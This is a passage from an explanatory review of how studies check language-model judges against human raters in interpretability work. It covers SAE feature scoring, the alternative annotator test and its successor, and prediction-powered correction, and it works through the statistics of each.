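If the human raters were themselves too generous, the right figure might be 60%, and comparing their scores with the judge's wouldn't reveal this. A judge that agrees perfectly with generous raters is just as generous as they are, and using it to score more features doesn't correct this bias.

Rater generosity matters less when the task has an answer key, as in the study for *C2R*, where people and the judge both predicted which texts activate a feature. The human check then tests only whether the judge does the task about as well as a person would.

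The check also covers only the kinds of feature in the sample. *C2R* used its judge to compare five kinds of SAE, but the 30 features that people saw came from only two of them. The judge may work equally well on the other three, but the human data can't show whether it does.

### What a judge does better than a person

A language-model judge that starts each trial afresh has no carryover, even after fifty trials on the same feature. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used this property when a judge chose between two descriptions of a neuron. The judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and a description won only if the judge chose it both times. A person would probably remember their first answer, so their second would not be independent.

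The procedure also stays fixed, so other researchers can run the same prompt again, at least while the model remains available. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that language models don't get tired or misread guidelines as people do, and that they sometimes do better than crowdworkers. *C2R* acknowledges that relying on a closed model, GPT-5-mini, makes its results harder to reproduce.

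Language-model judges also make it quick to repeat an evaluation. *C2R* scored the interpretability of one SAE in about ten minutes, using 128 features with 15 predictions each. This made it practical to score five copies of several SAEs, each copy trained from a different random starting point. The average score was 0.931 both with and without the paper's new training method, which is better evidence than a single run that the method does no harm. *C2R* also scored everything again with a second judge, GPT-5, which ranked the five kinds of SAE in the same order.

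Repeating a judge's evaluations can measure random error, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time will look consistent. Two judges from the same company may also share mistakes. Experiments by van der Ben and colleagues showed that automated scores can change a good deal when the judge receives different examples.

### Four human checks from 2026

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that control personality traits, such as extraversion, in a language model's answers. They strengthened or suppressed each candidate feature and had a judge decide whether the answers changed as expected for that trait. Three psychologists reviewed the same candidates.

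In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents' explanations of circuits in 84 small networks whose inner workings the researchers already knew. Two judges and two graduate students compared the explanations with the known answers.

The table sets these two studies beside *C2R* and the neuron study by Avrahamy and colleagues.

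| Study | Human check | Agreement between people and judge | Agreement between people | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three psychologists, 723 features | 103 features accepted by both, out of 138 and 286 | Kappa 0.74 | Keep a human audit |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | Three graduate students, 50 items for each of two tasks | Judge passed against two of three raters on one task and all three on the other | Not reported | Use the judge |
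| *C2R* | Three annotators, 30 features, 450 predictions each | 97.3% of predictions, score correlation 0.74 | Not reported | Use the judge |
| Khan and colleagues | Two graduate students, 62 to 110 items per measure | Kappa 0.75, 0.86 and 0.48 on three measures | Kappa 0.80, 0.96 and 0.46 | Drop the third measure |

### How a 97.3% match fits with a correlation of 0.74

In *C2R*, the match compares single predictions, while the correlation compares the features' scores. Each annotator made 15 predictions for each of 30 features, and a feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that were right.

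The match rates imply that the three annotators disagreed with the judge 10, 15 and 11 times out of 450. This is good agreement even after allowing for chance. If a third of the texts activated the feature and everyone marked a third of the texts, kappa would be about 0.94.

The correlation is lower because most features score close to the maximum. In the main experiment, the judge was right about 92% of the time for most kinds of SAE, so a typical feature has 13 to 15 correct predictions. If the people's scores and the judge's vary equally and have the same average, their correlation is

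$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the differences}}{2 \times \text{variance of the scores}}$$

Suppose the number of correct predictions per feature has a standard deviation of 0.9, and 12 disagreements fall on 12 different features of the 30. The variance of the differences is then 12/30 = 0.4, and the correlation is 1 − 0.4/(2 × 0.81) ≈ 0.75. If the sample had also included many opaque features, raising the standard deviation to 3, the same 12 disagreements would have given a correlation of 0.98.

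A correlation of 0.74 is therefore not evidence that the judge is bad, and a correlation of 0.98 would not have shown that it was better. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only thirty features, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.87. The three annotators' individual correlations with the judge were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86.

The more serious limit is that the judge has to detect small differences between SAEs. Four of the five kinds of SAE scored within 1.2 points of each other. If the 30 features came equally from the two kinds that people saw, one annotator's data could reveal a bias towards one of them only if it were about 3 points or more. The check therefore can't support a ranking of the top four, but the researchers don't need one because they claim only that their method leaves interpretability about the same. The fifth kind scored at least 3.6 points below the others,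 which is harder to attribute to the judge.

### Whether the judge or the question is at fault

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the judge accepted 286 of 723 candidate features, while the psychologists accepted 138 after discussing their disagreements. Both accepted 103 of these features. The judge therefore found 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, which is the figure the researchers emphasise. But the psychologists accepted only 36% of the features that the judge accepted.

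These counts imply that the judge alone accepted 183 features, the psychologists alone accepted 35, and both rejected 402. They agreed on 70% of the candidates, a kappa of about 0.31. A judge that rejected every feature would have agreed with the psychologists on 81%.

The psychologists had agreed fairly well with each other before their discussion, with an average kappa of 0.74, so the question was clear enough for people with the right training. The judge was much too lenient, and if the researchers had relied on it, they would have reported that 40% of the candidates worked instead of 19%. In their final procedure, a psychologist checks the judge's labels and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three.

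Such a judge can still save work as a filter. Someone who reviewed only the 286 accepted features would have 60% less to read, but would miss a quarter of the valid ones.

The language-model judges in the study by Khan and colleagues agreed well with people on whether an agent had correctly described a component's role (a kappa of 0.75) and the whole network's task (0.86). They agreed less on whether the agent's planned experiment would really test its hypothesis (0.48). But the two graduate students agreed no better with each other on that question (0.46), so replacing the judge with a third person might not have helped. People evidently have different ideas of when an experiment tests a hypothesis well enough.

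Khan and colleagues dropped this measure from their official results but kept it to diagnose where agents fail. They report its human ratings in the main text. This was a careful decision, because comparing people with the judges would not, by itself, have shown where the problem was.

The judges and the students ranked the agents in the same order despite the weak agreement. On a subset of 17 components, the students gave the plans of the four language models behind the agents average scores of 1.71, 1.41, 1.24 and 0.71 out of 2. The judges scored all the plans and gave averages of 1.85, 1.13, 1.00 and 0.76. Averaging over many plans removes much of the random disagreement. But the gap between the first and third models was 0.47 points for the students and 0.85 for the judges, so the judges' scores are a poor guide to how much better the best model is.

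### The alternative annotator test

A kappa or correlation doesn't tell researchers whether a judge is good enough, because people don't agree perfectly with each other either. The *alternative annotator test* of Calderon and colleagues therefore asks whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels it too. The test then has five steps:

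1. Leave out one rater, Ana, and treat the labels from the others, Ben and Carla, as the standard.
2. For each item, compare how well the judge and Ana agree with Ben and Carla. If Ben, Carla and the judge choose description 2 and Ana chooses description 4, the judge wins the item. If all four choose the same description, the item is a tie.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Ana, *ρ*_judge, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the judge, *ρ*_Ana. Ties count towards both.
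4. Test whether *ρ*_judge is greater than *ρ*_Ana − *ε*. The allowance *ε* reflects the fact that a judge costs less than a person, so a slightly worse judge may still be worth using.
5. Repeat this for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of raters against whom the judge succeeds, and it passes with a rate of at least 0.5.

With three raters, the winning rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the judge has to succeed against two of them.

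Avrahamy and colleagues used the test for two judges, with 50 items each and an allowance of 0.15. In the first task, the judge read a text that activated a neuron and chose the best explanation from five descriptions. On average, the judge did at least as well as the left-out rater on 89% of items, while the raters did at least as well as the judge on 81%. The judge succeeded against two of the three raters. In the second task, the judge chose between two descriptions. The averages were 89.7% for the judge and 88.5% for the raters, and the judge succeeded against all three raters.

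The judge's lead is smaller in the second result, although that result looks stronger. The lead is 1.2 points, or about half an item out of 50, and the judge passed because the allowance was 15 points. The test therefore showed that the judge was not much worse than these raters, which is all that its use required, but not that it was better.

A good judge can also fail a test with only 50 items. Suppose a judge and a rater are equally good overall, but one does better than the other on 20% of items. With the same allowance, the judge has only a slightly better than even chance of passing with 50 items, and a nearly nine in ten chance with 100. A judge that is 10 points worse than the rater has less than a one in ten chance of passing with 50 items. Passing a test of this size is therefore more informative than failing it.

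Comparing a judge with three raters is only weak evidence of how it would compare with other people. If the raters were a random sample, success against two of the three would be compatible with success against anywhere from 9% to 99% of all possible raters. A different panel could also change the verdict, since the judge in Narayanan's study agreed fairly well with experts but hardly at all with crowdworkers. Because the other raters' labels are the standard, a judge that shares their mistakes has an advantage over a rater who avoids them.

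In November 2026, a group that includes all three designers of the test published a successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). It no longer requires the same people to label every item. The new test repeatedly draws random items, each with at least three human labels, and replaces one of those labels with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

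In simulations where the right decision was known, the new test was correct more often than the old one, and about 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five ways of prompting each model, they passed in 95 combinations, though part of that gain may come from having five chances to pass. The results depended strongly on the dataset, so success on one labelling task is weak evidence of success on another.

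Both tests need at least three labels per item. Liu and colleagues had two human raters for each of their 40 features, and Khan and colleagues had two for each explanation, so neither study could have used these tests.

### A machine substitute for raters of image units

Researchers who study image networks can check an automated measure against a much larger human baseline. Klindt and colleagues tested their program for replacing human raters against crowdworker responses from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 comparison of nine image networks. Those responses had cost $12,000 to collect.

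The program does the crowdworkers' task of choosing which of two new images activates a unit more. It compares each new image with the nine reference images, using a standard similarity measure based on a separate image network's representations. It then chooses the new image that is most similar to any one of the nine.

Klindt and colleagues tested how well the program predicted people's choices for units from four parts of one network, ResNet-50. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC was 0.71 in the early layers, where units tend to respond to colours and simple patterns, and the predictions were worse in later layers. They call the program a good first proxy for people but, given these results, sensibly limited most of their later analysis to an early layer.

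Their later analysis, though, relies on a different score, the average similarity among the five images that activate a unit most. They preferred it because the program's accuracy was often close to 100% and so couldn't distinguish between units. They also applied it to a network trained on a different set of images. The human data support the general idea that visual similarity predicts what people find clear, but they don't directly validate the score used to reach the conclusions.

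This check had plenty of human data, so its limits come mainly from the program. But crowdworkers' choices are noisy, so even a perfect model of human perception would have an AUC below 1.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Researchers can also use human ratings to correct a judge's results instead of only deciding whether to trust it. One method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge scores a large set of *N* features, and people and the judge both score a small random sample of *n*. The corrected average is

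$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - J_j)$$

Here *J* is the judge's score for a feature and *H* is the human score. The first term is the judge's average, and the second estimates how far the judge is off.

In the example at the start of this section, the judge accepted 80% of 10,000 features. In the sample of 100 it accepted 80 and people accepted 70, so the correction is −10 points and the corrected share is 70%. The judge had accepted 12 features that people rejected and rejected 2 that people accepted, so the standard error of the correction is

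$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14 - 0.10^2}{100}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

The 10,000 machine scores add almost nothing to this error. The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 77%, which is far wider than the interval from the judge alone but is centred on the right value. The 100 human ratings alone would give an interval of 61% to 79%. Without the judge, researchers would need about 160 human ratings to narrow that to 63% to 77%.

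A poor judge can make the estimate worse. Suppose the judge used by Zhang and colleagues had scored 10,000 more candidates and accepted the same 40%. The correction would bring that figure down to the psychologists' 19%, but with a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 points for the psychologists' ratings alone. The error would be larger because the judge disagreed with the psychologists so often that its scores add noise. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight estimated from the data. Here the weight would be about a quarter, and the standard error would fall to 1.4 points. The 10,000 machine scores would then reduce the error little more than a few dozen extra human ratings would.

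The correction works for averages and for differences between SAEs, but it can't correct a single feature's score, because it doesn't identify which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. It also moves the judge's results towards those of the human raters, so if the raters are too generous, the corrected figure will be too high. Finally, the human raters must rate a random sample of the features that the judge scores. Liu and colleagues chose features with low, middle and high scores, so they would first have to weight each group by its share of all the features.
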